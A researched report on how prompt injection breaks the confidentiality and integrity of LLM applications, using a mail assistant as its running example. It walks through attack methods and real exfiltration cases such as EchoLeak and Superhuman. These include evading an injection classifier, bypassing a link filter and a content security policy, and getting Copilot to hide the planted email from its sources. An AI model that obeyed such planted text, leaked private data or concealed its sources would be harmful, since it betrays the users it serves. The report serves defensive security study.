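# How Manipulating an LLM-Based Application Breaks Its Confidentiality and Integrity

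## What an LLM application is, and what confidentiality and integrity mean for it

An LLM application is a computer program that sends text to a large language model (LLM) and uses the reply. The model takes a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and generates a likely continuation one token at a time. Chatbots, search assistants and coding tools are all LLM applications, and many now connect the model to private data and other software. These connections make them useful, but also give outsiders a reason to interfere. Someone who can add text to the model's input can sometimes make the model act for them instead of for the application's owner or user. Security researchers call this prompt injection.

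One example of an LLM application is a mail assistant that can search and read one person's mailbox, fetch web pages, and send email from that person's address. The software developer Simon Willison has long used nearly the same program as his favourite hypothetical target for attacks. In his running series of posts, *Prompt injection*, Willison (2025) describes the owner asking the assistant to find the latest email about a trip, extract the flight number and forward it to a partner.

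The program around the model sends the request to the model. The model replies with a tool call, a request in a fixed format, here to search the mailbox. The program runs the search, adds the emails it found to the text so far, and sends all of it back to the model. The model then replies with a tool call to send a message, and the program sends it. Ordinary code performs every read and every send, so the model never accesses the mailbox directly. This will be important for defences.

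### The parts, and the single text they become

| Part | In the mail assistant | Who can put text there |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Standing instructions and a list of tools | The developer |
| User message | The request about the flight number | The user, and anyone whose text the user pastes |
| Retrieved documents | Emails and attachments that match a search | Anyone who knows the address |
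| Tool results | Web pages that the assistant fetched | Whoever wrote the page |
| Memory | Notes from earlier sessions | Whoever wrote the text that the model copied into them |
| Surrounding program | Code that assembles the text and carries out tool calls | The developer, as code outside the model's input |

Much of this is untrusted content, meaning text that someone without authority over the task could have written. For example, the mailbox is meant to receive messages from strangers, so a stranger can write to it without a password.

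Before the model computes anything, the program joins all the text into one sequence. Developers wrap each part in role tags that label it as system text, user text, tool output and so on. Vendors train models to rank system text above user text and to treat tool output as information, not instructions. But the tags are just more input to the same computation, and nothing in the model prevents text inside a tool tag from acting as an instruction.

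Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, tested how much role tags determine which role several models internally assign to text. They wrapped identical passages of ordinary web text in different role tags and trained a simple classifier to tell from a model's internal activations which tag surrounded a token. Because the words were the same each time, the classifier could learn only the tag's effect on the activations. They then applied it to a short conversation about gardening and found that the model had, in effect, assigned roles by the style of the text. Passages written in the style of one particular role scored an average 85% probability of belonging to that role under the correct tags, 83% with all tags removed, and 85% when the whole conversation was tagged as a different role.

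That conversation is a case study on one open model, though Ye and colleagues report the same pattern in others. Their classifier measures what a model represents, which doesn't establish what it will do. But they also found that the degree of confusion, measured before the model produced any tokens, predicted whether an attack would succeed. Regardless of these measurements, the model's distinction between instructions and data is learned, and no mechanism enforces it.

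An LLM application's integrity can fail without an attacker. In June 2024, Willison described a demonstration chatbot that answered questions by searching the documentation of one of his software projects and adding the closest passages to the prompt. When asked about the meaning of life, it replied in the character of a gerbil because the search had retrieved release notes containing a sample command that instructed a model to play one.

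### What confidentiality and integrity cover

Security practitioners classify the harm an attacker can do as a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability. *Trust No AI* (Rehberger, 2024) groups flaws in commercial LLM products under these headings. It uses dictionary definitions, in which confidentiality means keeping private information secret and integrity means guarding information against improper modification. These definitions need to be slightly broader for an LLM application, because it also takes actions and gives answers.

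Confidentiality means that information reaches only those permitted to have it. For the mail assistant, this information is mostly data, such as messages, attachments, contacts and whatever is in memory. The assistant's actions can also disclose information, since every email and web page request sends something to whoever receives it. Its answers can too, if the wrong person can see them. Developers sometimes put sensitive material in the system prompt, believing it is private, but Rehberger points out that the prompt lies within the same trust boundary as the user's text, and users can often extract it.

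Integrity means that only authorised parties' intentions determine how data changes, what actions the application takes and what answers it gives. For example, the mailbox and the memory contain only what their owner put or accepted there, and the application sends email only when the owner wants it to. A summary of a contract reflects the contract, and the contract's author has not steered it with a hidden sentence. Integrity is harder to define for answers than for data or actions, because models make things up even when nobody manipulates them. A wrong summary is a breach of integrity in the sense used here only if an outsider deliberately caused the error.

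The two properties often fail together. If a stranger's email makes the assistant forward last quarter's sales figures to an outside address, integrity is lost when the assistant sends the message and confidentiality is lost when it arrives. Manipulation can also harm availability, which means that the service works when people need it. For example, planted text can make an assistant refuse to summarise an email.

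Any of these properties may hold always or only usually. A guarantee is a property that holds for every input the attacker can supply. If the mail assistant's program has no function for deleting email, and no other tool that could do it, such as a command line, then no message can make the assistant delete email. A model that has learned to ignore orders in incoming mail has only a tendency to ignore them, even if a strong one.

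A safeguard that usually works is good enough in most of engineering, but not in security, where the attacker chooses the input. If a defence has a 99% chance of stopping each attempt, independently of the rest, someone who sends a hundred messages has a 63% chance of getting at least one through. Assuming independence favours the defender, since a real attacker learns from each failure. This is why Willison calls 99% "a failing grade" in application security. He also quotes Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer, who said in October 2025, while listing the safeguards on a new browser product, that prompt injection "remains a frontier, unsolved security problem".

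Ye and colleagues draw a related distinction between two reasons a model might resist manipulation. It may recognise that the text came from a web page and so has no authority, however it is worded. Or it may recognise the wording because its training included similar attacks, in which case new wording may work. They think current defences rely on recognising the wording. How often manipulation succeeds has to be measured, and the rate varies enormously with how hard the attacker tries.

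### Direct injection, indirect injection and jailbreaking

In direct prompt injection, the person using the application types the manipulation, as when a visitor to a shop's support assistant gets it to reveal its system prompt. In indirect prompt injection, someone places the manipulation in content that the application reads, such as an email, a web page or a file, and the user is normally the victim. The indirect kind is the one to worry about for the mail assistant, because its only user already owns the mailbox.

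Jailbreaking is an attempt to get a model past its own content rules, the training and filters that make it refuse, say, to give instructions for a weapon. Willison distinguishes it from prompt injection, which requires an application that joins trusted text with untrusted text. He grants that the two overlap a good deal, and people use the terms differently. In a taxonomy that Willison noted in January 2024, the US standards institute NIST put jailbreaking under direct prompt injection. He considers this a misclassification. Ye and colleagues count a jailbreak as an injection only when it impersonates a role with more privilege than its author has.

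The dispute over terms matters in practice. A message asking the assistant to forward some sales figures breaks no rule against hateful or dangerous content, and the mailbox's owner might send the same request any day. A detector trained on jailbreaks therefore has nothing to flag. Whether the message is an attack depends on who wrote it, which the text alone does not show.

The history of prompt injection is slightly disputed. The company Preamble found the weakness while running classification tasks on GPT-3 and reported it privately to OpenAI on 3 May 2022. OpenAI acknowledged the report within half an hour. Preamble's *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3* (2022) made the correspondence public on 22 September. Riley Goodside had already demonstrated the effect publicly by then, which *Exploring Prompt Injection Attacks* (Selvi,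 2022) also records. Goodside asked GPT-3 to translate a passage that contained an order to output something else, and GPT-3 followed the order. It did so again after he added a warning to the prompt that the passage might contain tricks.

Willison (2022) proposed the name "prompt injection" in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, the day after Goodside's post, and most accounts credit him with it. Willison (2025) has since credited a Twitter user, @himbodhisattva, who asked on 13 May 2022 whether services built on GPT-3 might be open to "a prompt-injection attack".

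In all these early cases, an attacker typed straight into the application. In February 2023, Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues gave the first systematic account of indirect injection in *Not what you've signed up for*. They recognized that an attacker doesn't need access to an application that retrieves text by itself. The attacker can plant the text in an email, a public code repository, or a web page, perhaps one pushed up the search rankings. A user might also copy a passage from the attacker's site and paste it into a chatbot. This resembles direct injection, but the person entering the text is the victim.

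Greshake and colleagues demonstrated attacks on Microsoft's Bing Chat, code-completion tools and their own GPT-4 test applications. They compared processing retrieved text to running arbitrary code, and sorted the consequences into information gathering, fraud, intrusion, malware, manipulated content and loss of availability. One of their scenarios was an assistant that reads email, has access to personal data and sends email accordingly. They also saw that a mail client that can read and send email could pass the planted text on to the next mailbox.

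### Why the cure for SQL injection does not carry over

The name comes from SQL injection, a flaw found in websites since the 1990s. SQL is the language in which programs query databases. A carelessly written program builds its query by joining a fixed piece of SQL, whatever the visitor typed as a username, and a closing piece of SQL. A visitor who types a quotation mark ends the username early, and the database treats everything after the mark as more SQL, which can include a command to delete a table.

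Parameterised queries prevent this. The program sends the statement with a placeholder, such as `select * from users where username = ?`, and sends the username separately. The database treats whatever fills the placeholder only as a value, so it looks for a user with that name, however odd the name is. This protection is guaranteed because it does not depend on spotting hostile usernames. Programs that still build queries by joining strings remain exposed, but their developers know how to fix them.

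In his first post, Willison hoped for the same separation in language models, with the instructions passed in one parameter and the data in another. A reader pointed out that one GPT-3 model already accepted separate fields for instruction and input, and that the input field was still open to injection. The separation was lost inside the model, where both fields became tokens. Four days later, in *I don’t know how to solve prompt injection*, Willison (2022) wrote that he knew how to beat SQL injection but had no idea how to reliably beat prompt injection. By April 2023 he had added a note to the original post calling parameterised prompts "extremely difficult, if not impossible" on the current architecture of language models.

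The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) addressed the comparison in December 2025 because it thought it was misleading people. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, the centre's technical director for platforms research, writes that many security professionals assume the two flaws are alike and so expect a similar fix. A database engine carries out instructions, and it stores data or uses it in queries. In a language model, which has no such separation, "there is only ever 'next token'". His example is a recruiting tool that scores CVs, where one candidate has hidden a line in the document telling the model to approve it. Training models to prefer instructions, or marking the data more clearly, is an attempt to add a distinction that the underlying technology lacks. Such measures can still make attacks harder, and he recommends some of them for that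 reason.

None of these writers claims to have proved that a full fix is impossible. David C says there may never be one, and Rehberger says no deterministic fix exists at present. A future architecture might carry instructions and data along separate paths, but someone building a mail assistant on today's models cannot rely on that separation.

### The confused deputy

David C suggests a different model, from the older security literature, and calls the LLM an "inherently confusable deputy". The term goes back to *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988), which tells a story Hardy calls "nearly true", set about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers.

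Customers there could run a compiler, a program that translates source code into machine code, and name a file for its debugging output. The compiler also recorded usage statistics in a file in a system directory, so the staff gave it permission to write to files in that directory, which also held the billing records. One customer named the billing file as the destination for his debugging output. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the billing records were lost.

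Hardy concludes that the compiler held authority from two sources, the customer who ran it and the staff who installed it, and had no way to specify which it was using for a given write. The code was correct when it was written, and became wrong when somebody granted a permission elsewhere. Hardy also considers what the compiler could have refused. Refusing file names in other directories would have blocked customers who had good reasons to use them. The programmers could not have singled out that particular directory, because its name did not exist when they wrote the code, and some people were allowed to write there anyway. A check for the billing file by name would have missed the other sensitive files.

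The staff first patched this with a system call that let the compiler switch between its two authorities, but some programs soon needed more than two. Hardy argues for using capabilities, references that both identify a file and authorise writing to it. The compiler would hold one for its statistics file, and the customer would give it another for his debugging output. The customer would have no capability for the billing records, so he could not make the compiler write to them. Hardy and his colleagues built an operating system, KeyKOS, on capabilities.

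The mail assistant is a deputy in this sense. The mailbox's owner gives it its authority, meaning everything it may read, write or trigger. A stranger who emails a request cannot search the mailbox or send from the owner's address, but the assistant can do both.

Capabilities would fix the compiler's confusion but not the mail assistant's. A programmer can specify once which authority goes with which operation, and the compiler will keep to it. In the mail assistant, the model decides which operation to request based on all the text in front of it, including the stranger's. Even if the model is given two labelled authorities, the stranger's text can influence which one it picks. David C therefore argues that designers can fix a classical confused deputy but can only reduce the risk from a language model and limit the damage. He says they should do this mainly with safeguards in ordinary code,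 and should assume that an attacker may come to control any tools the model can call. He adds that if a system cannot tolerate the remaining risk, it may not be a good use for an LLM.

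## Who the attacker is and what a manipulated model puts within reach

The damage a planted email can do depends partly on how the model reacts to it, which nobody can reliably predict. Security researchers therefore assume the worst about the model and ask what the rest of the application still prevents. *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (Nikolić, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) assumes that whenever attacker-controlled content enters a model's context window (the text from which it computes its reply), the attacker can make the model output anything.

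The attacker can also make the model produce text that the attacker couldn't have written. A stranger who has never seen the mailbox doesn't know last quarter's sales figures, but can describe a message containing them and leave the model to fill them in. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) includes this ability in a formal model of agents, which are LLM applications that carry out tasks through tool calls. In that formal model, the LLM may obey anything it has read, and may compute the arguments of the resulting call from the agent's whole memory, including secrets. The full worst-case assumption is therefore that once attacker-written text is in the input, every later output may be whatever the attacker wants, computed from everything the LLM can see.

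Deleting the stranger's email from the input halfway through doesn't restore trust in later outputs, because the model's earlier replies are part of the text it reads next. A manipulated model can also reach data it hasn't read yet. If the assistant hasn't opened the payroll file but could search for it, an injection can make it request the search first. Dongol therefore treats any data that an injection could fetch as if it were already in memory.

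The attacker still can't rewrite the application. *Beyond Handcrafted Security*, an August 2026 paper, likewise assumes an attacker who can reach the model through one channel, such as the user's request or a web page, but can't modify the model's parameters or the program around it. That program controls whether each tool call runs.

David C gives designers a way to judge the impact of prompt injection without a formal model. If a system calls tools based on a model's output, he writes, the impact is the worst that could come of "giving an attacker direct access to those tools". Almost two years earlier, *Analyzing AI Application Threat Models* (nccdavid, 2024), written for the security consultancy NCC Group, had advised treating the model itself as a potential threat actor and denying it anything an attacker shouldn't have. David C also passes on a rule from an exchange between Willison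 and Baibhav Bista on X: when a model processes information from a party, its privileges drop to that party's. For example, a stranger can't search the owner's mailbox, so an assistant that has just read a stranger's email shouldn't be able to either.

The comparison with direct access is about right for actions but somewhat overstates the danger for data. An attacker with their own login to the mailbox would see the search results. If they instead manipulate the model into searching, the results go to the model, and the attacker learns nothing until some later output reaches them.

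### Two conditions for a loss

Data therefore loses its confidentiality if the model can read it and an outlet remains open afterwards. An outlet is any path that makes the application's output visible to the attacker. The order of events matters, because untrusted content can't affect an email the assistant sent before reading that content, and a secret that enters the input after every outlet has closed can't reach the attacker.

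A record or an action loses integrity if the program still lets the model change the record or trigger the action after the model has read the attacker's text. The attacker doesn't need a way to get data out of the application. A fraudulent payment moves the money even if the attacker never learns that it went through.

These conditions closely resemble two classical rules that *SPA* (2026) applies to agents. The Bell–LaPadula rule bars sensitive data from flowing to destinations that aren't authorised to receive it. The Biba rule bars low-integrity data from influencing actions that require more trustworthy inputs. Because a language model mixes everything in its input, a cautious designer has to treat each output as no less secret than the most secret input and no more trustworthy than the least trustworthy one.

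Some ways for data to leave the application are easy to miss. A developer might list web search as a read-only tool, but the query itself sends information to someone else. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) point out in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* that searching the public web can also have effects that outsiders see, such as a change in a website's visitor statistics.

Answers have the weakest protection. An application has to let its model answer, so an attacker can influence any answer the model writes after reading the attacker's text. This can happen even when the model doesn't mistake data for a command. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) describes agents that review papers or rank products. They have to read the material to judge it, so a hostile author can bias their judgment. The paper proposes requiring that the decision depend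 only on the task-relevant content of the material. This requirement is sensible, but a program can't enforce it by withholding a permission, because reading the material is part of the task.

### The mail assistant, one permission at a time

Suppose the mail assistant has all its permissions and has just read a stranger's message. The assistant can read every email and attachment and can reach the outside world by sending or fetching, so the stranger can obtain any of them. The stranger can also have the assistant send anything to anyone from the owner's address and write false notes into its memory, but can't have it delete mail.

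If the developer removes the assistant's ability to send mail, the stranger can no longer forge messages from the owner, but private mail is as exposed as before. Dongol's example is a summariser in roughly this position. Alice asks it to summarise an email after it has already looked up her account number. The email contains an instruction to fetch a page from the attacker's site with the account number in the web address. The attacker can then read the number from the request. Summarising the email doesn't require web access, so the program can revoke it as soon as the assistant reads untrusted content, without affecting the summary.

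If the developer removes fetching but keeps sending, the stranger can still have private mail forwarded to them, though the change shuts out attackers who could reach the model only through a web page. Removing both permissions keeps private mail private, provided the window that displays the answer doesn't load outside content, such as an image. Even then, the summary the owner reads may be false.

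Now suppose the assistant can still send email and fetch web pages but loses all access to the mailbox. Strangers can no longer reach the model by writing to the owner, but the author of a web page it fetches can. This attacker has less to steal, mainly the owner's request, the system prompt and the notes in memory. But taking away private data does very little to protect integrity, because the attacker can still have the assistant send a fake invoice in the owner's name to an address supplied on the page.

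Developers can also narrow a permission. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes an assistant asked to send today's schedule to the user's boss. The assistant fixes the two steps and the recipient before it reads the calendar, so a hostile calendar entry can't redirect the message or add another tool call. The entry can still change the body of the email arbitrarily. With the same restriction, the mail assistant could send only to the partner the owner named, but the partner might receive a wrong flight number or a passage of private correspondence not meant for them. Disclosing that passage would breach confidentiality even if the attacker learned nothing.

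A program that revoked sending after every read would make the flight request impossible, because the assistant has to read an email to find the flight number. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues accept this kind of loss. Their guiding principle is that once an agent has taken in untrusted input, that input must be unable to trigger any consequential action, and they acknowledge that agents built this way can't do arbitrary tasks. Willison calls the combination of private data, untrusted content and a way to send data out the "lethal trifecta".

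### Who is in a position to attack

The user's position is the easiest to attack from, because the user writes the request, sees the answer, and can reword an attempt that fails. An attack gains them something only if the application can read or do things that they can't. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (Siu, He and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an employee who asks an assistant for everyone's salaries, which are in a personnel database that the assistant can access and the employee can't.

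Even a yes-or-no answer can leak confidential information. nccdavid imagines an application that tells users only whether their joke is funny. A user can instruct it to base that verdict on whether a hidden word begins with a letter in the first half of the alphabet, then keep halving the range of possible letters. About five verdicts identify one letter, if the model answers consistently.

An attacker who supplies content controls an email, a document or a web page, and normally sees none of the conversation. Costa and colleagues assume that such attackers can tamper with data from untrusted sources and observe the effects of certain tool calls, but can't read the model's inputs or replies. In their example, a user asks the assistant to summarize the emails about a project and send the summary to a manager, and one of those emails tells the assistant to send the top message in the mailbox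 to an outside address. The attacker knows the attack worked when the message arrives. Dongol's formal treatment also allows for attackers who can observe a little more, by timing the agent's messages or seeing which requests the program refused.

The supplier of a tool writes the description that tells the model when to use it, and controls the results that come back. The supplier also receives the arguments of every call, so any call can leak data to them. Researchers disagree about whether to trust suppliers. Costa and colleagues assume that tool descriptions are trustworthy, while *What Guides the Agent?* (2026) treats outside providers of tools as untrustworthy, including servers that use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting tools to models. A tool description usually enters the input before the model does anything, so under the worst-case assumption, a hostile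 supplier makes the model's output untrustworthy for the whole session.

A supplier can also do harm without manipulating the model. Siu and colleagues describe a shopping tool that sends the order to the attacker's address and returns a false confirmation.

The harm an attacker can do by compromising a tool can depend more on the privileges of the agent that uses it than on the risk of the tool itself. *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services*, published in May 2026 by the Australian government's cyber security centre (ASD's ACSC) and agencies in four other countries, gives a hypothetical example about purchasing. An organisation gives an agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts. An attacker compromises a low-risk tool in the agent's workflow and gains the agent's privileges, which are enough to alter contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because every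 entry is recorded under the agent's own identity.

The attacker may be another customer of the same service, who sees the answers to their own prompts and can sometimes write content that influences other people's answers. nccdavid discusses an application that summarises a forum thread anyone can post to, and another that analyses several customers' financial records at once. A hostile customer can corrupt the summary that others read in the first case, and may get the assistant to return someone else's data in the second. Separate logins don't prevent either attack if the model's input or memory mixes material from several customers.

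A dishonest developer controls the program itself, and can rewrite the user's question on its way to the model and the model's reply on its way back. Neither the user nor the company that runs the model can tell that anything changed, because the user never sees what the model received and the company never sees what the user typed. An intruder who takes over the application can do the same. Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2023) tested this attack in *Identifying and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in LLM-Integrated Applications*, using a shopping chatbot built on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. When they rewrote the system prompt to favour a chosen product, human evaluators found that GPT-4 favoured it in every test, compared with none before.

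When the attacker is the application's developer, removing permissions from the model doesn't protect users, because the developer also writes the code that enforces those permissions. Jiang and colleagues propose cryptographic signatures that let the user and the model's provider check whether someone altered a message between them.

The loss also depends on what the application does, whatever position the attacker holds. The table below lists the usual cases. Many applications, including the mail assistant, combine all the roles.

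| Role of the application | Likely attacker | Victim | Asset | Property lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data access: it reads private data | Author of an email or web page, or another customer | The person whose data it is | Messages, files, memory, account records | Confidentiality, if an outlet is open |
| Tools: it changes records or takes actions | Author of content, or supplier of a tool | The person or organisation it acts for | Outgoing mail, payments, contracts, stored files | Integrity of data and actions |
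| User-facing, with an honest user | Author of content, or dishonest developer | The user | The answer, and decisions based on it | Integrity of answers |
| User-facing, with a hostile user | The user | The operator or its other customers | System prompt, internal records, promises made in the operator's name | Confidentiality, integrity or both |

### When an action is a breach

The two loss conditions describe what an attacker could reach, but they aren't enough to determine whether a particular action was a breach. That often depends on the action's context as well as the action itself. Siu and colleagues give the example of an order to delete a file. The deletion is legitimate if the file's owner asked for a clean-up, but the same tool call with the same arguments is a breach if the order came from text that a stranger planted. They therefore define security as a relation between an action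 and its context, which includes the user's request, the steps so far, the memory, the state of outside systems, who is logged in, and who may access what.

Their running example is a cooking assistant whose user asks it to find a healthy dinner recipe and order the ingredients. They set four requirements for the assistant, and failing any one of them is a breach. Task alignment means that the sequence of steps as a whole serves an objective the user authorised. Searching for recipes and checking the pantry serve the dinner request, but browsing flight prices doesn't. Action alignment applies the same test to each step. If the user only wants recipe suggestions, looking up their medical records fails this test, even though the assistant has permission to read them and its overall task is still dinner.

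Source authorisation means that the assistant takes orders only from authenticated sources. It fails if the assistant, while buying dinner, obeys an instruction on a recipe page to pay with the card ending in 9876. Paying by card is part of the task, but the choice of card belongs to the user. Data isolation means that information moves only where permissions allow. It fails if the assistant stores User A's grocery budget and mentions it to User B in another session. Siu and colleagues add that benchmarks usually reset the assistant's memory between tasks, so they can't detect such a leak.

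As this report uses the terms, data isolation protects confidentiality and the other requirements mostly protect integrity. Siu and colleagues also count cases in which an agent strays from its task without an attacker, which is a separate problem.

Recipes complicate the rule about sources because they are instructions from unauthenticated sources that a user may want followed. A user who says "follow this recipe" wants the assistant to obey the line about the oven temperature. Siu and colleagues therefore count an instruction as indirect prompt injection only if its source lacks authority and the resulting action doesn't serve the user's task.

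This exception makes the source check redundant in their formal definition, because every action must already serve the task and any action that does so qualifies for the exception. They use the payment card to show why the source check is needed, but the card would pass, since by their own account the purchase serves the shopping task. Judging the choice of card separately from the purchase would fix this, but someone would then have to decide which details of an action the user left open to the recipe.

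The framework is also hard to apply in practice, because a program would have to determine which part of the input caused a given action. Siu and colleagues call this an open problem in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. They present their tests as an ideal that real defences approximate. They reviewed 87 papers and found that the documented attacks all violate at least one of the requirements, though they don't claim that the list is complete.

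Checking the loss conditions requires much less information. A developer needs to know what the model can read, where its output can go and what the program permits, and can find most of this in the code and configuration. But the resulting rules can also block legitimate actions. A rule that blocks purchases after the assistant has read a web page stops both the hostile card instruction and the owner's grocery order.

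### Whether the worst case is too pessimistic

Vendors train their models to ignore planted instructions, and the models often do, so an attacker rarely has close to complete control over the output. Designing an application as if the attacker had complete control may therefore seem wasteful, especially when each permission removed makes the application less useful. *What Guides the Agent?* makes a milder assumption, that the agent is "honest but vulnerable", meaning it doesn't set out to violate the user's goals but may mistake malicious content for an instruction.

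The milder assumption probably better describes how current models fail. Honesty in this sense may make failures rarer, but it doesn't limit the damage from any one failure. Once the model has mistaken a stranger's order for its owner's, it uses all of its abilities to carry out that order. A model that is good at finding the right email and forwarding it to the right address will do this just as well for the stranger.

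Nikolić and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption is deliberately strong but argue that it fits the evidence. Researchers have delivered injections through many channels, and adaptive attacks, which are tailored to a known defence, reliably get past defences that lack a guarantee. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues compare the problem to one in computer vision, where small changes to an image can make a model misclassify it. That problem remained open after more than a decade of research, so they doubt that anyone will soon make a language model robust by itself. They think building a secure system around a vulnerable model is more achievable.

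The main reply to the objection, however, is that testing can't establish that no attack succeeds. Dongol makes this point about benchmarks of known attacks, and cites work by Nasr and colleagues, whose adaptive attacks bypassed twelve recent defences. A good score is evidence about messages like those in the test set, but David C points out that there are infinitely many ways to reword an attack. A guarantee has to cover untested inputs too. The worst-case assumption covers them because it doesn't depend on how the model responds to any input, so the conclusion still holds when the vendor replaces the model.

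The worst case does not predict how often attacks will succeed. Two applications with identical permissions may differ greatly in this respect, and an operator has good reason to prefer the one with the better-trained model. Dongol also observes that a program which denies every tool call trivially meets his definition of security, so someone has to check separately that the agent can still do its work. *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services* takes a cautious approach to this trade-off between security and usefulness, advising organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks.

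The worst case may be too optimistic, because it assumes that the program's restrictions hold. The NCSC issued interim advice on agents on 20 August 2026, after several incidents of unsanctioned activity by AI models. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*, it warned that agents may discover weaknesses in the technical controls around them. It also told organisations to count access keys and logged-in sessions as part of an agent's "blast radius". If the mail assistant gained a command line on a machine where its owner was logged in to a bank, the stranger who sent the email could reach the bank account too, even though the assistant has no banking tool.

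## How private data gets out

To steal private data, an attacker who can only plant text needs an application that has access to the data, processes untrusted content and can send data out. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) warned users of tool-calling assistants about this combination, which they can check for without reading the program's code.

A single tool can supply more than one of the three. A mailbox supplies private data and untrusted content, while a tool that opens web pages supplies untrusted content and a way to send data out. Willison (2026) notes that Anthropic's chatbot Claude has all three in an ordinary chat, because it remembers past conversations and can fetch web pages. A user can therefore be exposed without connecting any accounts.

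### From the planted text to the request that leaves

EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, shows each stage of a leak. Copilot answers employees' questions by searching their mailbox, files and Teams chats. Only employees can use it, but outsiders can add text to what it searches by emailing them. Aim Labs found the flaw in January 2025, and its head of research described it in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025).

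The attacker's text first has to reach the model. Copilot reads only the material its search retrieves as relevant to the question, so an email on one subject would come up for few questions. Ravia's team sent one long email divided into sections. Each section was presented as a guide to a different workplace subject, such as onboarding or leave, and contained the same instructions. The team was partly guessing, since Microsoft doesn't publish how Copilot's search works, but Copilot did retrieve the email when they asked about various topics.

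The email also had to get past a classifier that Microsoft had trained to detect prompt injection. Ravia's team addressed the instructions to the human recipient without mentioning an assistant, and the classifier let the email through.

Radware's *ZombieAgent*, the security company's account of attacks it found on ChatGPT, lists ways to hide instructions, including white text on a white background, tiny fonts and footers that people skip. Attackers can also put instructions in a link, which the victim has to click. In January 2026 the security company Varonis disclosed Reprompt, an attack in which one click opened the consumer version of Microsoft Copilot with the attacker's prompt already filled in. Copilot then fetched further instructions from the attacker's server, so inspecting the link could not have revealed everything Copilot would do. Microsoft fixed the flaw that month.

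Once the attacker's text is in the input, the model gathers the data. The EchoLeak email told Copilot to find the most sensitive information it could see, so the attacker didn't need to know what was there. According to Ravia, this could be anything in the model's context, including the chat history, the documents Copilot had retrieved, and details such as the user's and the organisation's names. The victim's question therefore helped determine what leaked. If the victim had asked about a planned merger, the merger documents would have been in the context along with the attacker's email.

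Ordinary access controls don't prevent this, because the assistant reads only what the victim is allowed to read. Ravia compares the email to an unprivileged program that gets a privileged one to open files for it, which is the confused deputy problem again.

The model then has to put the data into a form the outlet can carry. A web address can include a name or password in its text, while a file upload needs no conversion. Sometimes the model can send a reference instead of the data. In May 2026 Willison described a leak in Microsoft's Copilot Cowork, an agent with access to the user's OneDrive files. OneDrive can create download links that work without a login, so an attacker who obtained one short link could fetch the whole file.

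In the last stage, the encoded data leaves through an outlet. This stage varies more than the others, and vendors have mostly responded to leaks by closing the outlets.

### Images that load by themselves

Chat applications usually let the model format its answers in Markdown, a simple notation for headings, links and pictures. To include a picture, the model writes its web address, and the user's browser requests that address to display the picture. If the address points to an attacker's server, the attacker receives whatever text the model put in it, while the user sees at most a broken image.

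Microsoft had anticipated this, so Copilot's program removed external links and images from answers before displaying them. But Markdown offers several ways to write the same link, including one that puts the address on a separate line, and Ravia's team found that the filter didn't recognise these variants. This gave them an attack that worked if the user clicked a link, and the same gap let images through.

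The browser still blocked the image. Copilot's page had a content security policy, a list of domains from which the browser could load images, and the attacker's domain wasn't on it. Ravia's team searched the permitted domains for one that would pass a request on. A SharePoint service would, but only if the victim had first accepted an invitation to the attacker's site. A Teams service that fetches outside content needed no invitation. The browser requested the image from Teams, as the policy allowed, and Teams requested it from the attacker's server, with the stolen text in the address.

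The email also included an instruction to its recipient never to mention the email. Copilot followed it and left the email out of the answer's sources, so a victim who wondered about the broken image would see nothing there connecting it to the email.

Security professionals call such an attack "zero-click", though the victim has to ask Copilot something. Microsoft deployed a fix on its own servers in May 2025 and published an advisory on 11 June. Ravia writes that, to his team's knowledge, no administrator setting could have prevented the attack before the fix. Reddy and Gujral (2025) report in *EchoLeak* that Copilot now strips images and the overlooked kind of link from incoming external content.

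The official record of the flaw, which GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) reproduces, contains two severity scores out of ten, 9.3 from Microsoft and 7.5 from the US National Vulnerability Database. Both rate the effect on confidentiality as high. The scores differ because Microsoft also recorded a low effect on integrity and counted the flaw as affecting resources beyond the vulnerable component. The steps Ravia describes disclose data without altering any, although he writes of a complete compromise of Copilot's "data integrity". The only loss of integrity was in the answer, which contained an image the user hadn't asked for and concealed where it came from.

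The only people known to have used the EchoLeak attack are the researchers who found it. The US cybersecurity agency CISA marked exploitation as "none" three days after the advisory, and Microsoft said that no customers were affected. Reddy and Gujral therefore go too far in calling it the first known case of attackers weaponising prompt injection to take data from a production system. Most of the leaks below are also researchers' demonstrations. They show that the path existed in a real product, but give little evidence of how often criminals have used such paths.

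Filtering the chat window isn't enough if another program displays the model's text. Copilot Cowork could send email to its own user without asking for approval. Although nobody else received these emails, they could contain external images, and Willison explains that opening an email made the program displaying it send the request that carried the data out.

### Approved domains that store what they receive

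In EchoLeak, the approved domain only passed the data on. Some approved domains keep it, and let the attacker collect it later.

Superhuman is a mail program with an AI assistant much like the one in this report's running example. In January 2026 Willison described an attack in which a user asked the assistant to summarise recent mail that included a planted message. The assistant submitted the contents of dozens of other emails, including financial, legal and medical ones, to a Google Form controlled by the attacker. Superhuman's content security policy allowed images from docs.google.com, which also hosts these forms. Google Forms accepts entries sent in an ordinary page request, so a request to load an image from the form's address submitted the data. Superhuman treated the report as a high-priority incident and issued a fix.

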